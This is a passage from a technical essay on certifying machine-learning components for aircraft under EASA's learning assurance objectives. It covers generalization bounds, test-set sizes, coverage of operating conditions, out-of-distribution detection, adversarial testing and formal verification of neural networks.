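A VC dimension of one million is a modest assumption for a network with millions of weights. The log(1/δ) term, which is 3, is then negligible, so N/d must equal 10,000 times the logarithm of 2N/d. This gives N/d ≈ 124,000, or about 124 billion training examples. A camera taking ten images a second would need nearly 400 years to record that many, and consecutive images would not be independent. With a more realistic one million images, the formula limits the gap only to 0.83, which is almost uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

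The bound is loose because it holds for every model in the family at once, including models that have memorized their training data. The formula does not depend on the weights that training produced. EASA judges that for neural networks and other large models, such bounds are often too high to be useful unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data, but it leaves room for applicants to use tighter bounds later.

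### Bounding the error with a test set

In the meantime, EASA points to bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity, which a developer can calculate during testing. The developer freezes the model and then measures its error on n new examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that this measurement is far from the truth:

P(|E_out − E_test| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

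Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 examples. That is several million times fewer than the VC formula requires for the same gap, and the number is the same whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. EASA notes one drawback, which is that the applicant needs this large test set in addition to the training data. Reducing the gap to 0.001 also takes a hundred times as many examples.

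The saving depends on choosing the model before seeing the test results. Cima and colleagues warn that a developer who evaluates several models on the test set must control the process carefully or lose the guarantee. If a developer fixes 100 candidate models in advance, dividing δ by 100 makes the limit hold for all of them, and the test set grows only to about 41,500 examples. But this correction does not work if the developer keeps adjusting the model in response to the results.

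The fallback also makes LM-14 a weak check. If the applicant derived the bound from the test set, checking it against the same test set adds nothing. If the applicant used the VC formula and obtained a bound of 0.83, almost any test result would be consistent with it. LM-14 is informative only when the applicant has a tight bound from other data, and EASA says large networks usually lack one. EASA's anticipated means of compliance doesn't resolve this, since it calls only for the applicant to record evidence that the bound is valid.

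### Errors per image and failures per flight

When a model makes no errors in testing, its error rate can be bounded more tightly than with Hoeffding's inequality, which covers any observed error rate. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer who sees no errors in 18,400 trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1.6 in 10,000.

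The table applies the rule to failure rates that aviation permits. Pai cites the first from FAA guidance for small airplanes. The others are the limits in the notional hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues.

| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 per flight hour | 3,000 flight hours |
| Major | 1 in 10,000 per approach | 30,000 approaches |
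| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million per approach | 30 million approaches |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion per approach | 3 billion approaches |

A developer could plausibly collect enough evidence for the first two rows, perhaps with the help of simulation. Testing alone cannot provide enough for the last two. This is consistent with EASA's decision not to accept, at first, any learned component that contains level A or B items, but the reasons EASA gives are limited operating experience and missing means of compliance for the hardest objectives.

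The trials in the table are flight hours and approaches, but machine learning engineers usually measure error rates per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If an error on a single image caused a failure, even the limit for minor failures, 1 in 1,000 hours, would allow only one error in 36 million images. To support that rate, a developer would need about 108 million independent test images without an error. Most designs combine several images before acting, so they can tolerate far more errors per image, provided the errors don't all occur together. Developers therefore can't judge from a test score whether a model is safe enough without working out how the rest of the system uses its output.

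### What the MLEAP project found

EASA expected the research project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to refine both objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project over two years with EU funding and delivered their final report in May 2024. They studied data quality, generalization and robustness, and looked for practical ways to meet the harder learning assurance objectives. According to EASA's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, the final findings would also support the agency's rulemaking on AI.

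The researchers selected several generalization bounds and tried them on a small image classification problem. They then applied the bounds to the models in their three aviation applications, which transcribe air traffic controllers' speech, find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and help drones avoid collisions.

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in the *MLEAP* executive summary that the methods can give precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but they found the computed bounds "inconclusive" for deep networks. They also warn that some bounds that measure a network's complexity by the size of its weights correlate negatively with actual generalization. A developer who chose the model with the best bound of this type could end up with one that generalizes worse.

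The damage detectors, which use a popular family of object detection networks called YOLO, show that a vision model can work without having a useful guarantee. The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), states that the bounds calculated before testing were too large to guarantee the same performance on unseen data. It adds that the loss function used to train one version has no upper limit, which makes its errors hard to interpret. Many generalization bounds assume a limited range of error, so a developer may have to define a simpler measure, such as whether the model found the damage or missed it.

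Test data was scarce too. The researchers' first test set for lightning damage contained only eleven strikes, and the model missed four of them. Even if those strikes were an independent and representative sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 65%, at 95% confidence. EASA's fallback removes the problem of network size, but it cannot make up for such a small test set.

Galibert and colleagues conclude that developers need to supplement bounds with other analyses, including simulation, statistical tests and study of the errors. They also ask what 95% accuracy means for an application, and how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed. The distribution matters more for unintended behavior, because errors scattered over all conditions are a different hazard from errors that occur on every approach to one airport.

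### Tighter bounds in recent research

Researchers have improved considerably on the VC formula. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) start with a trained network too complex to bound directly. They train a surrogate model whose error they can bound, then compare the two models' answers on new, unlabeled data. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The original network's error rate therefore cannot exceed the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, and they can bound both.

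For a network that classifies handwritten digits with a test error of 0.5%, the best bound is 1.8%. When ResNet18, a common image network, classifies small photographs into ten categories, its test error is 5.8% and the bounds range from 17% to 82%, depending on the surrogate. Some older methods give much looser bounds, including one of about 10²¹ percent for ResNet18. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

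A plain test-set bound is still tighter. The usual test set for those photographs has 10,000 labeled images, and Hoeffding's inequality turns an error of 5.8% on it into an upper limit of about 7.4%, at the same 99% confidence. Bazinet and colleagues get their best result with a surrogate whose error they bound by testing. The practical advantage of their method is that part of the data needs no labels, which could help an aircraft developer with many hours of recorded video and few people to label it.

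Other recent results have similar limits. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports an error bound of 8.8% for a digit classifier with 4.2 million parameters, compared with a test error of 0.8%. An older method gives a bound of 947% for the same network. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) extends its experiments to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but the bounds loosen as the network gains layers. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the bound for the small language model GPT-2 is 14.8 bits, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. With less calibration data, the bound becomes worse than guessing.

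The models in these experiments classify digits, photographs and text, or predict words. None of the reported bounds is for a realistic aviation model, such as a detector that must locate a distant runway in a large camera image. EASA's 2024 judgment is out of date for some standard test problems, but these results do not overturn it for the vision systems that aviation companies want to certify. Even a bound that put the generalization gap at zero would describe only the model's average error.

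### A rare fault within a small average

The fuel-caution network, for example, fails to light the caution when fuel is low and the air is extremely cold. Suppose this combination accounts for one input in 10,000 and the network is right on all the others. Its true error rate is then 0.0001, a hundredth of the gap that the 18,400-example test allows. That test set would contain fewer than two such cases on average, and it has about a 16% chance of containing none. If two appeared, the developer could investigate them and find the fault, but the network would still meet its bound.

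The network does not fail at random on the other inputs. Pai points out that a frozen model is deterministic, so an input that produces a wrong answer once will produce it every time. The figure of one in 10,000 is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Every aircraft that enters it loses its caution, and a second copy of the network offers no protection because it fails on the same inputs. EASA recognizes this risk and asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

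The average also changes with the mix of inputs. An airline that flies mostly polar routes might meet the dangerous combination once in 100 inputs, so the model's error rate would be a hundred times higher with the same weights. Cima and colleagues treat it as essential to any performance guarantee that inputs in service match the distribution identified during development. Monitoring can reveal some departures from that distribution, but a monitor that checks one condition at a time would miss this combination because cold air and low fuel are each ordinary on their own.

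Some unintended behavior doesn't count as error. For the runway detector that relied on approach lights, both E_in and the estimate of E_out could be zero. The developer would then have an excellent bound for a model that had learned to detect approach lights instead of runways.

### Setting targets from the safety assessment

Part of this criticism has a good answer, because applicants can use a measure other than the average error over all inputs and all kinds of mistake. EASA suggests that they define the error with a measure that reflects the hazard, and describes how to connect it to the safety assessment. The applicant first lists the ways the component can fail, chooses a performance measure for them, and estimates how measured performance translates into a failure probability. The applicant then uses the generalization bound to add a margin, and accounts for any later processing that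 corrects or filters the model's output. If the margin is too large, the applicant can constrain the training further or change the system's design.

The usefulness of a bound depends on which errors it limits. In the MLEAP experiments, one version of the lightning-damage detector had a precision of 98.9%, so nearly everything it reported was real damage, but it found only five of the thirteen strikes. An inspector who relies on it to find damage needs a limit on missed strikes, and a bound on false reports would not provide one.

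Pai works through a complete derivation for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A network examines camera images, and conventional software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of twelve images. A missing warning is a minor failure, because the pilots are also watching for signs. Pai takes a limit for missed signs of 4 in 10,000 per flight from an earlier safety assessment. An average flight passes two "No Entry" signs, so the limit per sign is 2 in 10,000.

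The system misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the twelve images. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the probability of this is

Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from twelve. The result reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, and allows a gap of 0.012, half the distance to 0.124. With δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives a minimum of 26,393 independent samples. A network that misses one image in ten can thus be good enough, and the developer can trace that figure back to a safety requirement.

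The calculation assumes that misses in different images are independent. But twelve consecutive images show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in others. In the worst case, the network detects nine out of ten signs in every image and never detects the tenth. Its miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the calculation only sets the requirements and that the developer must verify them with realistic, correlated data. By the rule of three, checking the limit directly would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no misses.

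Pai also assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a sign. This excludes the behavior a search for unintended function would look for, such as an alert set off by a red advertisement. Pai says that omitting false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic, and plans to include them.

Including them makes the reply stronger than it first appears. The warning system either gives an alert or doesn't, so whatever the network has learned, it can do harm only through a false alert or a missing one. If the developer limits both, the limits apply to unintended behavior from any cause, including causes nobody has thought of. A component that produces a flight path or a written message can be wrong in many more ways, so its developer has less reason to trust that the list of failures is complete.

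Even for the simple system, the limits hold only on average over the expected conditions. To address this, EASA's sequence has the applicant look for regions of the operational design domain where errors are unusually high, then restrict or redesign the system. A developer could go further and set a separate limit for each region. With 100 regions, a gap of 0.01 in each and 95% confidence in all of them together, this would take about 4.1 million test examples in total. Even then, a fault that affects only a small part of one region could go unnoticed.

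## Can coverage of operating conditions replace coverage of code?

A separate error limit for each region of the ODD helps only if the developer has divided the ODD sensibly and has test data in every part of it. EASA's final checks depend on the same thing, because they replace DO-178C's structural coverage with coverage of operating conditions. Developers can use this substitute to find which of the listed conditions nobody has tested. It works best when a network's only inputs are a few measured quantities, and much less well for camera images, because a network can respond to features that nobody thought to list.

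### Writing the ODD

Developers begin with the operational domain (OD) of the whole system. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) treats the OD as a specification of the foreseeable operating conditions, which engineers record as requirements. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for the learned component. Under objective DA-03, the developer traces the ODD's parameters to those of the OD and adds any that matter only to the component, such as camera contrast.

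Each ODD parameter has a range, often narrower than the system's. Suppose an aircraft may land in visibility as low as 800 m, but its runway detector performs well enough only above 2 km. The developer can set the ODD's limit at 2 km, and the system must operate without the detector below that. EASA also allows a range wider than the system's in exceptional cases, because training on data from outside the system's range may improve the model's performance.

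The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For example, the sun never climbs high near the poles, so the range of sun elevation depends on latitude. If the developer ignored this, the ODD would contain combinations for which nobody could collect data.

Developers must also look for edge cases, where one parameter has a rare or extreme value, and corner cases, where several parameters do at once. EASA asks developers to identify which corner cases cannot occur. They must also define outliers and remove "inliers", which are wrong values that look normal, such as readings from a temperature sensor stuck at 15 °C.

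Under DA-07, experts on the system and the component review the parameters, ranges and dependencies for correctness and completeness. Any conclusion that nothing important is missing therefore depends on their judgment.

### Complete data and representative data

Objective DM-07 requires the applicant to verify the data throughout data management, including whether they are complete and representative with respect to the ODD. Data are complete if they cover every part of the ODD. To check this, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension per parameter, and counting the data points in each. Data are representative if the developer sampled them independently and from the right distribution. For example, if a fifth of all approaches take place at night, about a fifth of the images should show night approaches.

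The aims of representativeness and diversity conflict. If a condition occurs in one approach in 10,000, a representative set of 20,000 approaches contains about two examples of it. A developer who adds 200 more to test the condition properly makes it about a hundred times too common. EASA's slides on the MLEAP project call balancing the two aims "a delicate task". A developer can avoid the conflict by keeping two test sets, one sampled like real operations to estimate error rates and the other filled box by box to look for faults.

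For simple parameters such as altitude, EASA names standard statistical tests of whether data are representative, including the chi-squared test. It also wants applicants to set requirements for a technique before choosing it, so that they don't pick one just because their data pass it.

The chi-squared test becomes too strict as the data set grows. Suppose half of all approaches should be in daylight, and 50.2% of those in the data are. With 10,000 samples, the test statistic is 0.16, far below the threshold of 3.84 for rejecting the data at the usual 5% level. With a million samples, the same mismatch gives a statistic of 16, so the test rejects the data.

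Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, encountered this problem in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. They had 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters between aircraft, and the test rejected even a parameter that followed its intended distribution almost exactly. They also describe an earlier project by EASA and Collins Aerospace in which such tests could reject data that visually matched the target.

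They then measured how large the mismatch was. The results show that data can be nearly complete and still unrepresentative. The data on the relative altitude of the two aircraft filled about 90% of the bins, but most points lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence was 1.04, and the researchers count 0.5 or more as a failure. The same data counted as "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V.

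EASA sets no threshold for either measure, so Stefani and colleagues proposed their own. Some of the disagreement may come from a scaling error. Under their printed formula, the V they report for the parameter that failed the chi-squared test implies a statistic below 4, which would have passed easily. The target is also uncertain because they based it on expert knowledge rather than flight records, so a mismatch could come from errors in the data or in the experts' judgment.

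### All pairs of parameters

In its final checks, EASA wants test data from the whole ODD but asks for performance to be evaluated only over pairs of parameters. Arithmetic explains why. Suppose an ODD has ten parameters and the developer divides each into five bins. The number of full combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of bins, so the number of pairwise combinations is only

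45 × 25 = 1,125.

Every test sets all ten parameters and therefore covers 45 of these at once. Fifty well-chosen tests are enough for all 1,125.

A fault that needs three conditions can escape such tests. Suppose a runway detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway when the sun is low, water stands on the runway, and the aircraft is flying toward the sun. Any two of these conditions are harmless without the third. The tests might include these three:

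| Test | Sun | Runway surface | Direction of flight | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Standing water | Away from the sun | Correct |
| 2 | Low | Dry | Toward the sun | Correct |
| 3 | High | Standing water | Toward the sun | Correct |

Test 1 covers low sun with standing water, test 2 covers low sun with flight toward the sun, and test 3 covers standing water with flight toward the sun. The developer can mark all three pairs as covered, and the detector has passed every test. But it fails whenever all three conditions occur together, which happens in 5⁷ = 78,125 of the full combinations because the other seven parameters can take any of their values.

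This would be common. Ten parameters form 120 groups of three, each with 125 combinations of bins, for a total of 15,000 combinations. Fifty tests can cover at most 50 × 120 = 6,000 of them, so at least 60% go untested.

Real test sets are far larger than fifty, but real conditions are not spread evenly over the bins. If each of the three conditions occurs independently in 1% of approaches, each pair coincides once in 10,000 approaches and all three once in a million. A representative sample of 50,000 approaches would contain about five examples of each pair, but would have only a 5% chance of including an approach that triggers the fault. The developer could require coverage of all groups of three, which would take more tests, and would still miss a fault that needs four conditions.

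### What one test in a box can show

Coverage also depends on how the developer draws the boxes. Suppose the fuel-caution network's box for low fuel and extreme cold runs from 0 to 500 kg and from −60 to −40 °C. A tester who tries 300 kg at −45 °C gets a score of 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The caution lights, so the test passes and the box counts as covered, even though the caution stays off at −50 °C with the same fuel.

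The network is wrong in about 58% of this box, so a single test at a random point has a 42% chance of missing the fault. Ten random tests would almost certainly find it, but they would probably miss a fault that filled a thousandth of the box. EASA lets the applicant choose the size of the boxes and the number of tests in each.

In an earlier study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) count a box as covered once a single scenario falls in it. They call such coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Their target is to cover every relevant combination of bins, which is stricter than covering pairs.

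Their test case is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs, including the relative altitude and the time to the closest approach. Dividing these into bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and left out the system's previous advice, which reduced the total to 192,000. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft could not get close enough to collide in the time left or were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations. The simulation data had 1.97 million rows and covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%.

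The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The list of missing combinations is useful because developers can add simulations until every combination is covered.

Stefani and colleagues describe their reduction as conservative because it removes only combinations that are infeasible or not critical. That is reasonable when looking for missed warnings, but less so when looking for unintended behavior. When two aircraft are already moving apart, the right advice is usually none, and an unwanted command to climb or descend could bring them back together. Tests of the reduced set would not include that case. Leaving out the previous advice also means the tests may miss a network that wrongly reverses its own instructions.

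Even so, collision avoidance suits this approach unusually well. The network receives only the five listed quantities, so no unlisted condition can affect its output. The developer still has to find out how the network behaves between the tested points.

Späth and Daw addressed that problem in *Towards Detecting Unintended Behaviors in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2024), a conference paper on analyzing unseen points within the foreseeable operating conditions. Such points are the nearest equivalent of unexecuted code, because the developer has no evidence about what the model does there. They are harder to identify than unexecuted lines, which are visible in the program, because an unseen point looks like any other until someone runs the model on it and knows the right answer. Stefani and colleagues cite the paper when they explain why sampling and brute-force simulation cannot guarantee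 completeness. With many parameters, these methods either leave vast regions unexplored or need too much computing.

Other researchers try to make the space more manageable. According to Stefani and colleagues, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) divide the ODD of an automated vehicle into "micro-ODDs" and argue for the completeness of each one separately. Hirschle and colleagues (2024) estimate the density of the data to find thinly covered regions. Both approaches can direct testing to neglected conditions, but a developer still has to choose the parameters.

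### Measuring the coverage of images

For images, EASA concedes that checking only parameters such as brightness "might be too shallow", and that it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds". The MLEAP researchers therefore looked for methods that examine the data more directly, and EASA lists three of them in its means of compliance.

Entropy-based analysis measures how varied the contents of a sample are. If pᵢ is the share of an image's pixels that have shade i, the entropy is

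H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ, summed over all shades i.

An image of thick fog has low entropy because most of its pixels are nearly the same gray, while an image of a city has high entropy. An analyst can use entropy to find complex regions of a data set that probably need more examples. The result depends on what the analyst counts. If they count single pixel values, a photograph of a runway has the same entropy as the same pixels in random order, so entropy doesn't indicate whether the image shows a runway.

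Graph-based analysis sorts samples into a branching tree of feature combinations, such as night, then rain, then crosswind. The analyst counts how many branches together hold 25%, 50% or 75% of the data, which shows how unbalanced the set is. EASA recommends this method for low-dimensional data with engineer-defined features, so it does not apply directly to raw images.

Sample-similarity analysis compares one data set with another, for example the test set with the training set. It can show that the two differ, but a close match doesn't prove that either is complete, because both may have the same gap.

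MLEAP tried its selected methods on small practice data sets, then on larger familiar ones, and finally on the aviation applications. It obtained results for tables of numbers and for images, but nothing useful for its numerical representations of speech. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. Ideally, a method would isolate each factor, but none of those they tested could isolate even a subset. They describe the information from all the methods as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous expert analysis.

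They nevertheless found the results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods. A developer can therefore use the methods to find suspicious clusters and gaps in an image set, which an expert then has to interpret. The methods don't provide a measurement that would show an authority that the images cover the ODD.

### Features that nobody listed

The more serious problem is that a network may respond to something the ODD does not describe. Suppose a developer collects every runway image with one survey aircraft, and a strut of that aircraft is visible at the bottom of each frame. The network learns to locate the runway partly by its distance from the strut. The developer's ten parameters describe weather, light and position, and the test images cover all 1,125 pairs. Even covering all 9,765,625 full combinations would not expose the network's reliance on the strut, because the strut is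 in every image. On an aircraft without the strut, the detector may fail even in perfect weather.

*Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, the abstract of a talk on airborne software, describes how this kind of danger arises inside the network. Inputs unlike those in training can produce new patterns of activation, which lead to unexpected and possibly dangerous outputs. This suggests that one response is to detect unfamiliar inputs while the system is running, without having to know in advance what will be unfamiliar about them.

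EASA requires applicants to include such out-of-distribution detection among the component's requirements. An out-of-distribution detector examines the whole input, while an ODD monitor checks only the listed parameters. One simple design records the network's internal values on the training images and raises an alarm if the values for a new image are far from all of them. The images without a strut might well trigger the alarm, and the developer would learn that something had changed.

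Fraunhofer's *Out of distribution detection* notes that unfamiliar inputs can often lead to overconfident predictions, so the network's own confidence is not a safe substitute for a separate detector. That detector has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred normal images from a camera taking ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

EASA outlines a way to verify a related tool that judges whole data sets. The tool should give familiar data a high probability of belonging to the expected distribution, and unfamiliar data a low one. The test data need no labels, so this evidence is fairly easy to collect. But somebody must choose the unfamiliar examples, so they will also omit any kind of unfamiliar data that nobody thought of.

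Detecting unusual inputs does not help if the unintended behavior occurs on ordinary-looking ones. An image with low sun and a wet runway may resemble many training images, even though the network gets it wrong. And if a network relies on the strut, that reliance will not trigger the detector as long as the strut is in view.

The other reply is that an ODD does not have to be right the first time. EASA expects developers to refine it repeatedly during learning and to reassess it under DM-08. Galibert and colleagues likewise recommend using the trained model's behavior to correct the data. If errors or saliency maps point to the strut, the developer can add it to the ODD as an eleventh parameter with two values, present and absent. This doubles the number of full combinations but adds only 100 pairs, so the extra testing is manageable. The developer then has to collect the images without the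 strut that should have been in the data from the start.

However, revision depends on developers noticing a symptom, and a network that performs perfectly on every available image may not show one. EASA suggests that developers could stop revising once the model or component meets certain performance requirements, but a detector that relies on the strut would also meet them.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes building the ODD from recorded data instead of writing it by hand. The method places a mathematical function around each data point and combines these functions into a continuous, bounded region. It can capture dependencies between parameters that experts would struggle to write down, and developers can update the region as new data arrive. But the region can only include quantities that were recorded, so it could not account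 for whether a strut was in view if nobody logged that.

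## What can stability and robustness checks show?

Even tests that fully covered the ODD would not show how a network behaves between the tested points. EASA addresses part of this gap with stability and robustness checks, in which developers disturb the training data, the inputs or the operating conditions and look for unwanted changes. One of these checks is the most direct search for unrequired behavior among the learning assurance objectives. Developers can also perform some of the checks with mathematical proofs. For a network with many inputs, however, each proof usually covers only a small region around one example, so even thousands of proofs may show little about the space between those regions.

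### Disturbing the training, the inputs and the conditions

Objective LM-11 concerns the stability of the learning algorithm. The applicant analyzes how the trained model changes when some data points or labels change, or when training starts from different random values. EASA wants evidence that the learning process is repeatable, but the same analysis could expose unintended behavior. Suppose a developer trains the fuel-caution network twenty times on records that contain no cold flights with low fuel. Some runs might produce the harmful weight of −3 and others a harmless 0. All twenty networks would score perfectly on the test set, but their outputs would differ for 300 kg of fuel at −50 °C, which would show that the data do not determine the answer there. The developer would have to compare outputs across the ODD, not just test scores, to notice this. Agreement among the networks would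 be weaker evidence, because runway detectors trained on images that all show the same strut might all learn to rely on it.

Under LM-12, the applicant verifies that small disturbances expected in service, such as sensor noise, do not change the trained model's output too much. The check must cover the whole ODD, including edge and corner cases, and the size of the disturbances should be realistic for that ODD.

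LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera. The test cases include edge and corner cases, inputs outside the expected distribution, and "adversarial" cases. Galibert and colleagues point out that the ISO/IEC standards on AI use "robustness" for both adverse and regular inputs. An applicant who relies on evidence from another industry therefore has to check whether it concerns adverse or regular inputs.

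Under IMP-09 and IMP-10, the applicant repeats the stability and robustness checks on the inference model. This matters because aircraft hardware may calculate less precisely than the training computer. At 300 kg and −46.6 °C, the fuel network's score is 0.02, so the caution comes on. If the aircraft's processor rounds the temperature to the nearest degree, the score becomes −0.1 and the caution stays off. EASA leaves adversarial cases out of its list for IMP-10, which is strange because rounding can create new ones. A separate objective on preserving the model's properties may catch some of these cases.

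### Adversarial test cases

EASA's adversarial cases do not come from the requirements, so developers need another way to find them. Researchers usually use an attack, a program that calculates how the output responds to each input value and then changes the inputs in the most damaging direction.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack when testing stability, as a simplified detector shows. Suppose the detector's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and brightness from 0 to 1. If noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.01. If an attack moves each pixel by the same amount, but in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 1. A developer who tested only with noise could easily overestimate the detector's worst-case stability by a factor of 100.

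An adversarial attack starts from the learned weights, while most of the other checks start from a requirement or a list of operating conditions. Explanation methods also start from the weights, but a saliency map needs interpretation. A successful attack produces a specific input and the wrong output it causes, which the developer can investigate much as a conventional programmer investigates a line of code that no test has executed.

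The developer still needs a rule for recognizing a wrong output. The rule is simple for inputs close to a known example. If a change to a runway image is too small to see, the model's estimate of the runway's position should not change. For inputs farther from known examples, someone has to know the right answer. *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) explains that attacks can generate counterexamples but cannot guarantee that a network has none, even when they find none.

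EASA suggests adding the adversarial inputs to the training data and retraining the model. Retraining may correct those cases, but it produces a different network that may have new faults on other inputs, so the developer has to search for adversarial inputs again.

### A proof by hand

Formal verification can settle whether a counterexample exists in a given region. The engineer first states a property that should hold there. For local stability, Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, takes an example X, a region Ω of disturbed inputs around it, and limits l and u on the output. For a network f with one output, the property is

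max over Z in Ω of max(f(Z) − u, l − f(Z)) ≤ 0.

If the largest value is zero or less, the output stays within the limits everywhere in the region; otherwise, at least one input in the region produces an output outside them.

The fuel caution is small enough to verify by hand. Its score is max(0, 5 − fuel) − 3 · max(0, −4 − temperature), with fuel in hundreds of kilograms and temperature in tens of degrees Celsius. For a test at 300 kg and −42 °C, with errors of up to 50 kg and 2 °C in either direction, the property to verify is that the score stays above zero, which means the caution comes on.

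1. Fuel ranges from 2.5 to 3.5, so the first hidden unit ranges from 1.5 to 2.5.
2. Temperature ranges from −4.4 to −4.0, so the second unit ranges from 0 to 0.4.
3. The score is therefore at least 1.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.3.

This proves that the caution comes on at every point in the region, including untested ones. If the temperature error can reach 4 °C, the second unit's output can reach 0.6, and the lower limit on the score falls to 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3. The input that produces this score is 350 kg at −46 °C, and the developer can run the network on this counterexample to confirm that the caution stays off.

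Simple ranges are often too pessimistic. Suppose another small network converts a score s into the brightness of a lamp:

b = max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1)

The engineer wants to prove that b is never negative for s between −2 and 3. The first unit ranges from 0 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, so the ranges alone allow b to be as low as −2. But both units depend on the same s, so the first cannot be 0 while the second is 2. The engineer can resolve this by splitting the problem at s = 1. If s is at most 1, the second unit is 0 and b equals the first unit, which is never negative. If s is above 1, b is s − (s − 1) = 1, which completes the proof.

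Verifiers automate this combination of bounding and splitting. Some pass the network to a general solver as a set of constraints. For a unit with input a, which lies between L < 0 and U > 0, and output h, an exact encoding is

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ U · z, h ≤ a − L · (1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

When z is 1 the constraints force h = a, and when z is 0 they force h = 0. The solver searches for inputs that satisfy the constraints for every unit and violate the property. If it proves that none exist, the property holds.

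The difficulty is the number of splits. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of z, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Verifying a bearing monitor

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarizes a study of formal methods for learning assurance that the agency and Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, completed in April 2023. The partners concluded that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behavior. They demonstrated such checks on a deep network that estimates, for maintenance staff on the ground, the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. They also found that the tools needed further development to handle larger models with more inputs.

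*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists monotonicity among the properties. For example, if signs of wear increase, the estimated life should not rise. This kind of property is useful because engineers can derive it from physics without knowing the exact answer for every input.

Collins engineers described more of the method in a separate paper, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023). They began with global properties, which should hold across the whole input space, and made verification practical by replacing each with local properties around the test points. They combined abstract interpretation, which calculates bounds much as in the fuel example, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They call the local properties representative of the global ones, but they left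 empirical evidence for this substitution and a mathematical limit on the error it introduces for future work. Without such a limit, the proofs cover only the neighborhoods of test points, and applying them to the whole input space remains an assumption.

Galibert and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the MLEAP project a year later. They found that engineers could verify most stability and robustness properties only locally, except in some cases with few inputs. They judged statistical methods suitable for LM-11 and formal methods unsuitable, because a training algorithm is probably too large to verify. Both kinds of methods are suitable for checking the stability of a trained model. Only formal methods give strong enough guarantees about reachability, meaning which states a system could ever enter. Most of the tools were still academic. The researchers recommended combining methods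 to examine as much of the input space as possible.

Their experiments covered the project's aviation applications and others from space, cars and healthcare. They concluded that developers can apply EASA's stability and robustness requirements in practice, but this does not establish that applying them rules out unintended behavior.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". An annual competition shows how the tools have progressed since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, proving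 the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

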